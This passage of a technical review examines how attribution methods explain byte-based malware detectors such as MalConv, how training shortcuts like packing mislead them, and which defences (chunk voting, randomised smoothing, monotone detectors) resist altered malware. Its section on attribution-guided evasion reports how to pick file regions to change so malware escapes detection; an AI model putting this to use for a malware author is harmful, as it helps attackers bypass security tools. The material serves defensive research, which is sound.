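Sampling error also tends to follow a normal curve. This could explain why the weights looked normal in Sun and colleagues' plot, since most of them would be noise around zero. Sampling error can't explain the weights above 0.1 unless the fits used very few queries, because 0.1 is about eight standard errors from zero in this example.

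### One maximum per filter

MalConv's design gives a better reason to expect concentrated influence, because only the largest response of each of its 128 filters affects the score. In later versions, which use 512-byte windows, the score of a 2 MiB file therefore depends on at most 128 of its 4,096 windows, or 3.1% of its bytes.

If an investigator divides that file into 512 regions of 4 KiB, at most 128 of them can contain a winning window. Overwriting any one of the other 384 or more leaves the score unchanged, unless the fill produces a new maximum. The limit matters less for small files. A 512 KiB file has only 128 regions of this size, so all of them could contain a winning window.

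Several filters often select the same window. In 2017, Raff and colleagues counted 26,232 filter responses that indicated malware across 224 files, an average of 117 per file. About 60% of these were in the PE header. A header of 1,024 bytes spans only two or three windows, so dozens of filters must have shared them. A score therefore depends on well under 128 distinct windows.

Raff and colleagues chose maxima over averages because they expected informative content to be rare. If a filter responds to only one of 4,096 windows, the maximum preserves the full response, while the average divides it by 4,096. Maxima also produced better results in their tests.

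By contrast, engineers at Avast found that replacing averages with maxima made their network, which processed files of up to 512 KB, about 20% worse. In 2020, Raff and colleagues trained the Avast design with maxima on files of any length and got 85.8% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for MalConv. They point out that averaging could not have improved this result by 20%, because there was not enough accuracy left to gain. File length may explain some of the disagreement, since one informative window makes up a larger part of a short file.

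This disagreement complicates the explanation of the published weights. If the AvastNet that Sun and colleagues trained also takes averages, then taking maxima can't fully explain the pattern in the weights. That network would have no limit of one window per filter, yet its weights fall into the four ranges in almost the same proportions as MalConv's.

The two networks had the same training data, and the researchers probably used the same or similar files and regions for both. Some of the similarity may therefore come from file sizes, region sizes, sampling error, or shortcuts in the training data that both networks learned. A simple check would be to compute the same table for an untrained network or one trained on randomly assigned labels. If the proportions were similar, the original table would mostly reflect the method.

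The limit of 128 windows also doesn't apply to gradient-boosted trees or to transformers such as the one by Eljamal and Hendawi, so how concentrated their weights are has to be measured separately.

### Concentrated weights and dispersed evidence

Fleshman and colleagues suggested that MalConv and the n-gram model withstood their 2018 occlusion experiment because both used features from throughout the file. Even a network that uses at most 3.1% of a large file can do this, because the bytes it uses can be widely scattered. For example, twenty windows of 512 bytes make up only 0.5% of a 2 MiB file. If they lie 100 KB apart, overwriting a continuous 2 KB stretch removes at most one of them.

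The runner-up windows also limit how much MalConv's score changes when a winning window is removed, because the filter's output falls only to its second-highest response.

A hypothetical detector has a single filter, and its score is the filter's largest response. A file has 100 regions. Regions A, B and C produce responses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the other regions and the fill produce 0. Overwriting A lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.9, because B's response is now the largest. Overwriting B or C alone does not change the score.

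Least squares with coin-flip masks gives a different result. If a mask keeps A, the score is 1.0 regardless of which other regions it removes. If it removes A, the score is 0.9 half the time, 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.65. The weight of A is the difference, 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C and 0 for the rest.

All the weight is therefore in 3% of the file, although occluding any single region lowers the score by at most 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still classifies the file as malicious after any two regions are occluded. The regression and the occlusion test are consistent, because influence can be concentrated in a small part of the file while the verdict remains robust.

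Raff and colleagues give an example of filters switching windows in a real network, MalConv2. In one malicious file, no filter selected a certain region without the network's mechanism for suppressing parts of a file. With the mechanism, other regions lost influence and ten filters selected that region instead. The experiment did not overwrite any bytes, but overwriting them would make a filter switch windows in the same way.

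The 2018 experiment's design would also make influence look more dispersed, since it used smaller regions than the later study, did not choose them for MalConv and counted only changed verdicts. Fleshman and colleagues did record the models' confidence in their other test, which made small, harmless changes to each program, and found that it changed by less than 1% on average for both models. But many of these changes added new content, which leaves MalConv's existing maxima in place unless the new bytes produce a larger response. One would therefore expect a small effect even if the network relied on very few windows.

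*RS-Del* (2023), which presents a defence against altered malware, gives stronger reason to think that files contain redundant evidence. It trains a version of MalConv on files with bytes deleted at random. To classify a file, the detector makes many such copies, classifies each one and takes a vote. With 99% of the bytes deleted from every copy, it was 98.1% accurate on one dataset, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary MalConv on complete files. If malicious files could be recognised only from one or two short passages, hardly any copy would have kept enough of those passages.

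The result was weaker on a second dataset, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9%. Deleting scattered bytes also differs from overwriting regions, because the remaining 1% still comes from the whole file and roughly preserves how common each byte value is. The researchers trained the network specifically for such input and noted that ordinary classifiers usually perform poorly on it. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to use evidence from all over a file, but an ordinary MalConv may rely on much less of it.

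### Commercial antivirus products

Antivirus products seem to depend on much smaller parts of a file. *RS-Del* also reports a test of a commercial set of YARA rules on a sample of programs, in which 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, a quarter of one MalConv window.

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported a similar pattern for eleven antivirus products, ten of them commercial. The bytes that decided a detection made up less than 1% of the file. The regions the paper's model predicted to be decisive covered an average of 0.05% of the file, or about 500 bytes in a 1 MB file, and ranged from 0.02% to 0.08% across products.

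This agrees with the 2018 finding that antivirus products lost more detections than learned models when a small region was overwritten. A product that relies on a few hundred bytes has no other basis for detecting the file if those bytes change, unless another rule also matches it.

However, the 0.05% is not directly comparable with MalConv's limit of 3.1%, because the antivirus figure covers bytes that can change the verdict, while MalConv's limit covers every byte that can contribute to the score, including many that make little difference. A fair comparison would apply the same measure to both kinds of detector on the same files.

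The antivirus figure may also be too low for the products' detections in general. The study used files of at most 1 MB and concentrated on those with fewer than 20 decisive positions, about 93% of the malware it examined. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour simple detection rules. A product's machine-learning component could use far more of the file, so its detections would be more likely to fall in the excluded 7%.

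### Measuring concentration in each file

A study can avoid the problems of a combined table by measuring concentration within each file and then reporting the median and range across files. The most direct measure is the share of the total weight that the k heaviest regions hold:

T_k = (sum of the k largest absolute weights) / (sum of all absolute weights).

Absolute values prevent positive and negative weights from cancelling out. If all d regions have equal weights, T_k is k/d, which is a useful baseline. With 100 regions, for example, the top five would hold 5% of the total absolute weight.

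This share can't be calculated from the largest weights alone. For the file whose header received a weight of 0.93, Sun and colleagues list only the next two weights, −0.0277 and −0.0272. If the file has 100 regions, the other 97 weights could all be near zero or all be nearly as large in magnitude as the third, so the top region's share could be anywhere from 26% to 94%.

A second measure, the effective number of regions, does not require a choice of k:

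N = (sum of absolute weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

N is 1 if a single region has all the weight and d if all the weights are equal. For the single-filter detector above, with weights of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, N is 2.8.

Both measures depend on region size, so a study should also report the smallest share of the file's bytes that holds half the total weight. This share is easier to compare across studies that divide files differently, although it can't correct for regions too large to locate the evidence precisely.

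Sampling error makes influence look more dispersed than it is. Suppose one of 500 regions has a true weight of 0.4 and the others have none. With 10,000 queries and residuals of 0.2, each of the other weights is typically off by about 0.003, but these errors add up to about 1.6. The top region then appears to hold about 20% of the weight instead of all of it, and N is about 24 instead of 1.

One remedy is to choose the top k regions using half of the queries and estimate their signed weights from the other half. The errors then tend to cancel out when the weights are added, and choosing the largest estimates no longer exaggerates them. The total must also be a sum of signed weights, because errors would accumulate in a sum of absolute values.

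A better remedy is a deletion test that overwrites the top k regions together. The share of the score that disappears is

D_k = [f(original file) − f(file without the top k regions)] / [f(original file) − f(blank file)].

For a deterministic detector, this takes one extra query for each k after the original and blank files have been scored. Sampling error can affect which regions the investigator selects, but not the measured fall in score. The result depends on the fill. The table compares the two shares for the single-filter detector.

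| Regions | T_k: share of the weight | D_k: share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 10% |
| A and B | 75% | 20% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% |

A large T_k with a small D_k means the heaviest regions have substitutes elsewhere in the file. If D_k then jumps as k increases, as it does here at the third region, the investigator has found the last substitute. If it instead rises steadily over dozens of regions, the evidence is more likely dispersed. As in any deletion test, randomly chosen regions provide the baseline.

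For a detector that returns only labels, the equivalent measure is the smallest k at which the verdict changes. It depends on how far the original score was above the threshold, so two files with equally concentrated evidence can have different values. It is also only an upper limit on the number of regions needed, because a different selection might change the verdict with fewer regions.

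## What the influential regions contain

After finding the regions with most of the weight, an investigator examines the bytes in them. Attribution supports only the claim that the detector uses these regions, but reports often combine this with claims that the regions are malicious and that the detector is wrong to use them.

An analyst has to work out what a region's code or data does when the program runs to show that the region is malicious. Showing that the detector is wrong to use the region requires evidence that it would make fewer mistakes on new files without it. A routine that encrypts a victim's documents is malicious even if the detector ignores it. A web address in a digital signature is harmless, but a detector may be right to count it in a file's favour if malware authors seldom sign their programs. Sun and colleagues treated the model's use of a region as an error when they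 concluded, from a weight of 0.93 on one file's header, that the model relied on false causes.

### Integrated gradients and the file header

In 2019, Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads the first 1 MB of a file. The method compares a file x with a baseline x′, an input that should produce no response. The attribution of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

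The calculation moves in a straight line from the baseline to the file, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance input i has moved. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). For example, if a score equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, but the average gradient along the path from 0 to 2 is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the score. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line give a good approximation.

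For MalConv, the path runs through the embedding instead of the byte values. The points along it do not correspond to any file someone could submit, and computing the gradients requires access to the network. Demetrio and colleagues used an empty file, which contains only padding, as the baseline.

The attributions that Demetrio and colleagues print appear to come from a single malicious file. The .text section received a large share of the attribution, but the COFF and optional headers, the two main parts of the PE header, received more. Some bytes of the DOS header pushed the verdict towards malicious and others towards benign, although Windows ignores nearly all of them. They concluded that MalConv had learned mostly from headers, and showed that altering the DOS header alone could change verdicts.

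The baseline makes the DOS header result harder to interpret. Demetrio and colleagues note that most of those bytes are the same in every Windows program, so they can't help separate malicious files from benign ones. They still differ from padding and can receive attribution for that reason alone. The changed verdicts are better evidence that the network responds to these bytes' values.

Perasso and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2025 with the same method and baseline, on 210 malicious files and 210 benign files from a new Windows 11 installation. One of their two networks was again a MalConv trained on EMBER. The table shows each region's share of the attribution. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the regions they measured, and it includes the PE header.

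| Network and files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% | 15.5% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| Second network, benign | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Second network, malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 30.8% |

Code received about half of the attribution, and the PE header can't have received more than a third on average. The overlay received none, but most of the files were longer than 1 MB, so neither network could read to the end, where the overlay is. Slack bytes in benign files received a large share even though they do nothing, which is harder to explain. This may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its own programs, since all the benign files came from Windows.

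The way each study added up attributions could explain why headers ranked ahead of code in the 2019 file. Demetrio and colleagues added signed values, whereas Perasso and colleagues' printed algorithm adds squares. Suppose three code bytes have attributions of 3, −3 and 1, and a header byte has 2. The signed totals are 1 for the code and 2 for the header, so the header ranks first. The sums of squares are 19 and 4, so the code ranks first. In a long code section, many positive and negative values can cancel out.

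### Features an analyst would recognise

Coull and Gardner reached a more favourable conclusion in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019). Their network reads the first 100 KB of a file and has five convolutional layers, compared with MalConv's one. They trained versions of it on 7 million and 16 million files. The second network in the table above has the same design, but its developers trained it on EMBER.

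Coull and Gardner explained whole verdicts by applying a gradient-based form of SHAP to six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware families. This method draws its baselines from real programs, in this case a set of 4,000, instead of using one empty file. If a byte matches the byte at the same position in a baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero and that comparison gives it no credit. Content that all programs share in the same place therefore gets little credit overall.

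The remaining features looked familiar to an analyst. In the WannaCry worm, a checksum of zero pushed the score towards malicious, and the network also responded to a missing entry for a digital signature and to the names of imported functions. The Rich header, a block of build information that only Microsoft's linker adds, pushed the score towards benign. Its contents are scrambled, so Coull and Gardner think the network had learned to detect whether the block was present. Its presence would be a useful signal because a fair amount of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi. The network's lowest layer also responded to common sequences of instructions, but these were not among the features important to the final verdict.

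Like Demetrio and colleagues, Coull and Gardner found that a network relied on the headers. The checksum and the signature entry are fields of the optional header, and the Rich header comes just before the PE header. Coull and Gardner attribute the contrast between the two studies' results to their network's depth and the amount of training data, but the studies differ more in how they describe the headers' contents. A zero checksum could account for some of the header attribution that Demetrio and colleagues considered misleading.

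### Code, imports and a web address

Sun and colleagues added up the weights of all regions in each file's code section. They write in the text that code accounted for roughly 50% of the weight in half of the files, but in the caption of the corresponding graph they write that about half of the code sections contributed little. They concluded that data sections also matter, and that earlier work on altering malware had neglected them.

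A 50% share of the influence means little without the size of the code section. If code makes up 80% of a file's bytes, it has less influence per byte than the rest of the file, but if it makes up 20%, it has more. Negative weights can also push the share above 100%. If the weights of the code regions add up to 0.8 and those of the other regions to −0.3, the code's share of the total is 160%.

Sun and colleagues also looked inside some of the most influential regions. One that pushed AvastNet towards a malicious verdict contained an import table listing IsDebuggerPresent, a function that malware often calls to check whether someone is analysing it. One that pushed MalConv towards a benign verdict contained the web address of DigiCert, which issues certificates for signing software.

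These explanations are plausible, but each weight applies to a whole region of 4 to 8 KB, which contains much else. Replacing only the web address or only the function name would show whether the detector responds to it. IsDebuggerPresent is also weak evidence of harm, because Microsoft's standard runtime library calls it and many ordinary programs therefore import it.

### Compiler habits and certificates

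Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, asked whether feature-based detectors learn harmful behaviour or only traces of packing. They used TRUSTEE, which fits decision trees to a detector's outputs across a whole dataset and ranks the features that the trees use. This gives a global explanation, unlike region weights, which explain the verdict on a single file.

The files came from a collection of 50,724 programs that Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues published with *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020). Mohammed and Zhang made six mixes of 8,792 files each. The malicious half of each mix was entirely packed, while the packed share of the benign half rose in steps from none to all. They trained a neural network five times on each mix, then examined the bytes around the top features and counted the files that contained them.

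When the benign files were all unpacked, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV", which occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. These four bytes are instructions that save values at the start of a function, in a pattern typical of Microsoft's compiler, and packing hides them. Once the mix included packed benign files, byte patterns from digital certificates mostly replaced "QQSV" as the top features, and they remained the top features even when every file was packed. Gradient-boosted trees trained on the same mixes gave similar results.

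Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85–90% of the important features were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text, and that the rest reflected behaviour. That split seems to fit the features' share of total importance better than their share of the count. For three mixes, they list the top three features of every run. Sequences of instructions, which they count as behaviour, make up 13 of these 45 entries (29%) but hold only about 15% of the total importance.

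They also ran the analysis on EMBER, where a single feature had an importance of 1.0 in two of the three runs. They inferred that the detector depended on one feature at a time. But importance is a share of what the surrogate tree uses, so a value of 1.0 means only that the tree used no other feature. The top feature was a measure of byte entropy in one run and an imported function in another, which suggests that several features could have served the trees equally well.

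"QQSV" also makes the results for code harder to interpret. It occurs in the .text section, so a region-based method would attribute its influence to code. Perasso and colleagues found half of the attribution in that section, and that half could include compiler patterns like this one as well as malicious instructions.

### Why the studies differ

| Study | Training files | What the detector reads | Method |
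|---|---|---|---|
| Demetrio and colleagues | EMBER | First 1 MB | Integrated gradients for each byte |
| Perasso and colleagues | EMBER | First 1 MB or 100 KB | Integrated gradients for each byte |
| Coull and Gardner | 7 or 16 million files, mainly from security companies | First 100 KB | Gradient-based SHAP for each byte |
| Sun and colleagues | Malware without headers, benign Windows software | First 2 MB or 512 KB | Least squares on regions of 4 to 8 KB |
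| Mohammed and Zhang | Packed malware, six benign mixes | Extracted features | Decision trees fitted to the outputs |

Training data limits what a detector can learn. The malicious files that Sun and colleagues used for training had no headers, so their networks could not have learned the zero checksum that Coull and Gardner found. The two networks that Perasso and colleagues tested had different depths but the same training data, and they gave code similar shares. This is some evidence that depth is not the main reason for the disagreement, although Perasso and colleagues did not examine which features the networks had learned.

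Input length also affects which regions are influential, because certificates are usually at the end of a file. If a network reads only the first 100 KB of a large program, its input includes the header field that points to the certificate but not the certificate itself. A detector that reads the whole file can respond to the certificate directly. Attribution would therefore highlight different regions for the two detectors, although both have learned that signed programs are more often benign.

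The researchers judged for themselves which features were meaningful. Coull and Gardner regarded a missing signature entry as a sensible feature because analysts use it too, but Mohammed and Zhang classed certificate patterns as artefacts, meaning traces of how someone built or packaged a program. Their categories are also hard to apply consistently. They call "QQSV", which is four push instructions, a compiler artefact, but they count the sequence jump, move, push, push as behaviour.

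Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose a more systematic check. Two people would independently map features to catalogues of known malware behaviour, and a score would measure how well a file's top features match the behaviours recorded for that file. Shuffling the mapping would show how much agreement to expect by chance. They say agreement would make an explanation plausible but not prove it correct. They also plan to test whether the score is higher when the detector's verdict is right.

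### Shortcuts and sound evidence

A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in the training data but fails on new files. Packing is the best-documented case. In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues found that packing benign files with UPX reduced an n-gram model's accuracy on them from 92.1% to 74.8%. They attributed this to an uneven mix of packed files in the model's training data.

In 2020, Aghakhani and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on packed malware and unpacked benign files. It flagged 2.64% of new unpacked benign files as malicious, but 23.40% of packed benign files. In another experiment, they packed the benign training files with one set of packers and the malicious ones with another, then swapped the packers for the test. Accuracy was at most 12.57%, far worse than guessing, because the classifier had learned to identify the packers.

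A byte region can be good evidence that a file is malicious even if it doesn't cause the harm. *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017) showed that networks restricted to header bytes could match or beat a model with hand-made features from the same part of the file. Raff and colleagues later tested a header-only network on files from a source it had not trained on, where its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 88.1% for MalConv. On new files from the source it had trained on, its accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 89.6% for MalConv. The unfamiliar source may have been easier, since its benign files came mainly from a clean Windows installation.

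Aghakhani and colleagues also provide evidence for this view. They used the same packer for every file in training and testing, so a classifier could not rely on the choice of packer to identify malware. Even so, header features alone gave more than 90% accuracy for each of nine packers. The most useful feature was usually the size of the program's initialised data, but its relationship to malware depended on the packer. Malware had larger values than benign files with Themida and smaller values with Petite. The feature was therefore informative within each packer, but a rule learned from one could be wrong for another.

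Some metadata transferred better than the full set of features. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary files, half of the benign ones packed, and tested it on programs that they had packed with Petite. It wrongly flagged 74.85% of the benign programs with all the features, but only 8.44% with the Rich header alone. This advantage disappeared with packers that usually strip the Rich header, and the classifier flagged nearly every benign file packed with them.

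More recent evidence suggests that packing need not dominate a detector's verdicts. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) trained models on 67,000 malicious files from 670 families and found no correlation between packing and classification accuracy. Their tools recognised a packer or similar protection in only 22% of the malware, so packing may have been less strongly associated with malice than in other datasets. They also found that static features gave better results than records of what the programs did when run, so features closer to behaviour are not automatically more reliable.

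The certificate patterns and "QQSV" show the difference between the two kinds of cue, although Mohammed and Zhang call both artefacts. "QQSV" disappears when someone packs a benign program, so a detector that relies on it will treat packing as a sign of malice. The certificate patterns can still appear in a packed program because developers can sign it after packing. In the mix with 80% packed benign files, one certificate pattern occurred in 70% of the packed benign files, 62% of the unpacked benign files and 5% of the malicious files. Finding it multiplied the odds that a file was benign by about 13.

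That factor depends on how often malware authors include certificates. If a third of malicious files carried them, it would fall to about 2. A byte pattern also shows only that a certificate is present, not that the signature is valid.

### Tests that could decide

The most direct way to test whether a cue is a shortcut is to train one detector with it and another without it, then compare their errors on later files from a different source. The cue is useful if the detector trained with it makes fewer errors, even if the bytes have nothing to do with harm, and it is a shortcut if that detector makes more. Testing on files from the original collection can't distinguish the two cases, because a shortcut by definition works there too.

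Balancing a cue means making it equally common in both classes of training files. Aghakhani and colleagues did this in steps, by adding benign programs packed with the same nine packers as the malware. The false alarm rate on packed files fell from 99.76% to 16.03%, so most of the original errors came from the association between packing and malware. But the classifier then relied heavily on the headers of compressed archives stored inside programs, which were much more common in the benign files. Mohammed and Zhang saw a similar shift, from "QQSV" to certificates. After balancing one cue, researchers need to repeat the attribution to see what has replaced it.

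Balancing packing completely would require packed and unpacked files in both classes, but neither study included unpacked malware. Aghakhani and colleagues discarded the 5,752 malicious files in which they detected no packing, partly because a manual check of 20 found unpacking routines in 18. In their experiment with files as found in the wild, replacing all the unpacked benign training files with packed ones raised the false alarm rate on unpacked files from 3.18% to 16.24%.

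Cues are also hard to remove. Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted whole programs, leaving almost nothing of the original visible, and a classifier still reached 72.67% accuracy. It relied on file size and entropy, because the benign programs in the collection were larger. Without those two features, accuracy fell to 56.85%. It fell to 50%, the level of chance, only after the researchers also chose the remaining features from a balanced set of encrypted files.

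Someone with only black-box access can't retrain the detector, but can submit files with known labels in which the cue and the class disagree. In 2020, Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 Windows system programs with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal. For 553 of the programs, at least five of the six static machine-learning products they examined flagged the file. Those verdicts were wrong, since packing had not made the programs harmful. But a packed system file is unusual, and a product might reasonably treat it as suspicious. Testing legitimate software packed by its own developers would give a fairer estimate of how often the cue causes false positives in these products in normal use.

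## What attribution means for evasion and for defence

A malware author can use region weights to find where a detector is sensitive to change, and the detector's developer can use them to repair it. Evasion is harder than it looks from the weights, because changing a heavily weighted region may break the program or leave the verdict unchanged.

### From a weight to a working evasion

Studies from 2019 to 2024 found that changes to malicious files evade detectors more often when attribution guides where to make them. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported a success rate against MalConv of 24% for changes at random places and up to 59% for guided changes. Against AvastNet, the rate rose from 39% to 45% with one kind of guided change and fell to 35% with another. The comparison is inexact because the random test combined two kinds of change, while the guided tests used one at a time.

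In *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors*, Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared how often changes at high-attribution and low-attribution places in the same section of a file evaded MalConv. In code sections, changes succeeded for 57% of files at the places with the highest attribution and for 18% at the places with the lowest. They did not test random places, and they had full access to MalConv, which an outsider would not have. Their SHAP baseline was 100 malicious files, so the SHAP values explain how a file's score differs from typical malware's, not a benign program's.

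A high weight on a byte region doesn't mean that changing it will produce a working evasive program, because the altered copies in an attribution query don't have to run. Aryal and colleagues measured their highest success rate, about 75%, when they altered a part of the PE header where, as they acknowledge, such changes break the program. Even changes designed to be harmless can break a program. When Sun and colleagues ran ten of their altered malicious programs, one crashed.

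Weights are also specific to each file. Aryal and colleagues found that the resource section's average effect across 500 files had the opposite sign from its effect in one of those files, and they concluded that each file needs its own explanation. Altering a file can also change its weights, so Sun and colleagues re-estimated them in every round, which helps explain why they needed thousands of queries per file.

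Redundant evidence is another obstacle. In the three-region example, each copy of the string has a weight of 0.40, but removing either copy alone leaves the score unchanged. A weight also describes the effect of one particular fill, and other replacements may lower the score less or even raise it. When Sun and colleagues put random bytes in random places, only three malicious files evaded MalConv, while five benign files were flagged as malware.

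### Auditing and retraining

A developer can use attribution to audit a detector for cues it should not depend on. After finding one, the developer rebalances the training data or drops the feature, retrains, and measures again. The search should rank regions by absolute weight, because Aryal and colleagues found that regions pushing towards benign were about as vulnerable as those pushing towards malicious.

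Perasso and colleagues scored detectors by the share of attribution on code minus the share on irrelevant areas. MalConv scored 0.29, and a network with Coull and Gardner's deeper design scored 0.25. But when Ponte and colleagues trained their own copies of both, the deeper network was far more robust to altered malware. Where a detector's attribution falls is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its errors.

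A more direct test changes only the suspected cue. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) added a meaningless patch to 9,000 test images. This changed 33.5% of the predictions of an image classifier that had learned the patch as a shortcut, and 1.2% of those of a matching model that had not. Updating the first model with counterexamples reduced that share to about 10%, still about eight times the unaffected model's rate, and raised accuracy on the affected class from 48.3% to 80.5%. Because any retraining can change predictions, the experiment also included updates with random images and with matched images that lacked the cue.

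An outsider can apply perturbation-based attribution to a malware detector because it requires only queries. Accuracy alone may not show which cues a detector relies on. Mohammed and Zhang required more than 90% training accuracy in all 30 runs of their packing experiment, yet the detector's main cue changed from a compiler pattern to certificates as the mix of files changed.

Honest users benefit from such repairs. In the 2018 packing test by Fleshman and colleagues, MalConv's accuracy on benign programs fell from 90.7% to 68.1%, or about 23 more false alarms per 100 benign programs. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) concludes that models can classify packed files if their training accounts for the mix of packers and the packers are not too novel. In 2023, Dambra and colleagues warned that newer packers could target static models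 specifically. An audit therefore needs repeating as packers change.

Retraining can be quick. Ponte and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees in four minutes after extracting the features. Dropping a feature is riskier than rebalancing, because header fields and certificates can be sound evidence.

### Chunk voting

An audit can only remove shortcuts that someone has found. Another defence limits how much any region can affect the verdict, whatever the detector has learned. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, do this by letting separate chunks of a file vote:

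1. During training, the network receives one randomly placed chunk from each file, for example 512 bytes, with the file's label.
2. To classify a new file, the detector cuts it into consecutive chunks of the same length.
3. The network judges each chunk without access to the others.
4. The majority decides, and a tie counts as malicious.

Suppose a file has 100 chunks, of which 70 vote malicious and 30 benign. Someone then changes bytes in place in 19 chunks. In the worst case, all 19 votes switch from malicious to benign. The other 81 votes can't change because their chunks are the same as before. At least 51 malicious votes remain, so the verdict is certain to hold.

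In general, let n_m and n_b be the numbers of malicious and benign votes. A malicious verdict survives any in-place change that touches at most Δ chunks if

n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

The factor of 2 appears because each switched vote takes one from the malicious side and adds one to the benign side. In the example, Δ can be as large as 20, which would produce a tie. A change to p consecutive bytes touches at most ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks of z bytes. With 512-byte chunks, the verdict is therefore safe against any change to up to 9,728 consecutive bytes, or 19% of the file. Scattered changes can use up the margin with far fewer bytes, because two bytes can touch two chunks.

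The votes also provide an attribution without extra queries, and Gibert and colleagues suggest showing them to analysts. Overwriting one chunk changes the count by at most one, whatever the rest of the file contains. Two copies of a string in different chunks therefore can't hide each other's effect on the count, although they can hide each other's effect on an ordinary detector's score.

Insertions break this guarantee. A single byte inserted near the start shifts everything after it, so every later chunk has different contents and may vote differently. Gibert and colleagues address this by padding the headers and each section with zeros to a whole number of chunks before the vote. New content between sections then occupies its own chunks and doesn't change the original votes. The condition becomes n_m ≥ n_b + Δ, so the file in the example would still be classified as malware with 40 new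 benign votes. An insertion in the middle of a section would still shift the rest of that section.

The network also can't use evidence that spans chunks, so it can't connect an imported function with the code that calls it or compare the section table with the sections. The vote may miss a harmful routine in a large, otherwise ordinary program even if nobody has tried to disguise it.

On unaltered files, chunk voting reduced MalConv's accuracy from 96.96% to 96.06%. It reduced the accuracy of a version of Avast's network more, from 98.69% to between 95.1% and 96.2%, depending on chunk size. The table shows the share of files for which MalConv with 512-byte chunks gave a correct verdict that was certain to hold. All the files were 1 MB or smaller.

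| Size of the change relative to the file | Changed in place | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | Not tested | 0% |

Gibert and colleagues also combined several evasion methods on 500 malicious files. Detection fell from 94.2% to 33.0% with the ordinary MalConv and from 96.8% to 85.2% with chunk voting.

### Randomised smoothing

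Randomised smoothing also relies on a vote, but among randomly altered copies of the whole file. *RS-Del* makes these copies by deleting bytes, and a related method masks bytes instead. A small edit to the file only slightly changes which copies the detector is likely to draw, so it can't overturn a clear majority. This guarantee holds only with high probability, because the detector classifies just a sample of the possible copies.

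This approach keeps more of the evidence that spans a file. In tests by Gibert and colleagues, MalConv with random deletion was 98.09% accurate on unaltered files, better than the ordinary version. But the guarantee covers much smaller changes, and they cite a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes. Under the combined attack, detection fell to 66.0% with random deletion and to 25.0% with random masking, which was worse than no defence.

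*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) reports 98.56% accuracy for a smoothed MalConv after 10% of the bytes are corrupted. This corruption is closer to noise than to a change designed to mislead the detector, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness to evasion.

The vote also takes time. Ponte and colleagues used 100 copies per file, and their speed scores imply about 1.7 seconds per file for MalConv with random deletion, compared with 0.02 seconds without it. They estimate that computing the guarantee would take about 4,000 copies. At the same pace, that is more than a minute per file, a long wait for someone opening a program.

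### Scores that added content cannot lower

Enough benign-looking additions can outweigh the malicious content in either kind of vote. Monotone detectors prevent this because adding content can raise their score but never lower it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) builds such a detector by allowing no negative weights. For example, an ordinary model might add 0.5 to the score for a suspicious string and subtract 0.3 for a certificate. Under the constraint, the certificate's weight becomes zero, so adding a certificate doesn't change the score.

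If a network restricted to non-negative weights has separate, competing outputs for benign and malicious, those weights can still raise the benign output and so lower the malicious score. Gibert and colleagues report that a publicly released non-negative MalConv had this fault.

The features must be monotone too. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that histograms usually are not. If a histogram records each byte value's share of the file, adding zero bytes lowers the share of every other value. To make an EMBER model monotone, a developer would therefore have to change or remove such features as well as constrain the trees.

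*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. It represents an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A network converts each string into 200 numbers. MalSets takes the largest value in each of the 200 positions across all the strings, then sums these maximums with non-negative weights. Adding a string can't lower any of the maximums, so it can't lower the total.

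None of the five evasion methods Herzog and colleagues tried, all limited to additions, succeeded against MalSets. The maxima alone did not provide this protection. When the researchers kept the maxima but allowed negative weights in the final layer, attackers with full access succeeded about 97% of the time. MalConv also uses maxima with an unrestricted final layer.

The drawback is that the detector can no longer use evidence that an app is benign. MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4%, which is 20% lower than the 48.1% of the version that allowed negative weights. The other monotone models scored between 23% and 65% lower than their ordinary versions. Even so, MalSets did better on unaltered apps than ten of the twelve established detectors in the comparison.

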